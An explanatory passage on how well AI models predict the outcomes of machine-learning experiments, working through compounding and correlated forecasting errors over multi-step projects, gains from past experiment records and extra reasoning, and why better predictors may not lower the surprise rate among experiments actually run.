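Research projects consist of many experiments, each of which builds on earlier ones. If a forecaster is right 82% of the time, as the best model was in Bansal and colleagues' tests, and the errors are independent, the chance of being right on ten steps in a row is

0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

To have an even chance of getting all ten predictions right, the forecaster would need to be correct about 93% of the time on each step. Even without that improvement, the chance of getting at least eight right is 74%, so a project that can tolerate two mistakes would often succeed.

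Errors are unlikely to be independent and may cluster in certain projects, since prediction accuracy varied widely between tasks. Suppose the forecaster is right 97% of the time on half the projects and 67% on the other half, which still averages 82%. The chance of ten correct predictions in a randomly chosen project rises to 38%. But that chance is 74% for the easier projects and only 2% for the harder ones, and the forecaster may not know which kind a new project is.

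A long chain could also be harder to predict than its separate steps. Bansal and colleagues always gave the models they tested the program's current score, but someone who skipped the experiments would have to predict the fifth change without having measured the effects of the first four. If accuracy started at 82% and fell by two percentage points at each step, the chance of ten correct predictions would be about 4%. Changes can also interact. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, found overlapping gains in their study of algorithmic progress. Bansal and colleagues did not test forecasts of whole sequences but suggest doing so in future work.

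Researchers can limit the problem by measuring the result every few steps, which stops earlier errors from affecting later forecasts. After five steps, the independent forecaster still has a 37% chance of having made no mistakes.

### Whether better predictors will reduce surprises

Predictions are likely to improve as AI models learn from more experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, records of past experiments raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27 for new changes in the same research setting, and the knowledge also carried over to other settings. When AI agents could run only a limited number of experiments, records from the same setting increased their best gain by 15.8%, and records from other settings by 11.6%. Adding records could help more than switching models or using more reasoning. Laboratories routinely produce such records,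 so the improvement from them should grow.

More reasoning also helped the strongest models in Bansal and colleagues' tests, but the two weakest barely improved. The share of variation explained by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 35% at the lowest reasoning setting to 49% at the highest.

But as Jaffe and Sherburn note, better prediction also changes which experiments people run, since it frees computing power for the cases still in doubt. In the earlier example, researchers ran 400 experiments and guessed wrong on 120. Suppose a better predictor lets them skip half of these, and they guess wrong on 40% of the 200 that remain. Wrong guesses fall to 80, but the error rate among experiments they run rises from 30% to 40%. If they then use the freed computing power to run 200 new experiments that are just as hard to predict as the remaining ones, they will guess wrong on 160 in total, up from the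 original 120.

Better predictors should therefore reduce the number of surprises on a fixed set of questions. But the surprise rate among experiments that people actually run may stay the same or rise, even as prediction replaces more of the old experiments. To measure progress, researchers would have to keep testing new predictors on the same kinds of question, including some whose answers they already consider obvious.
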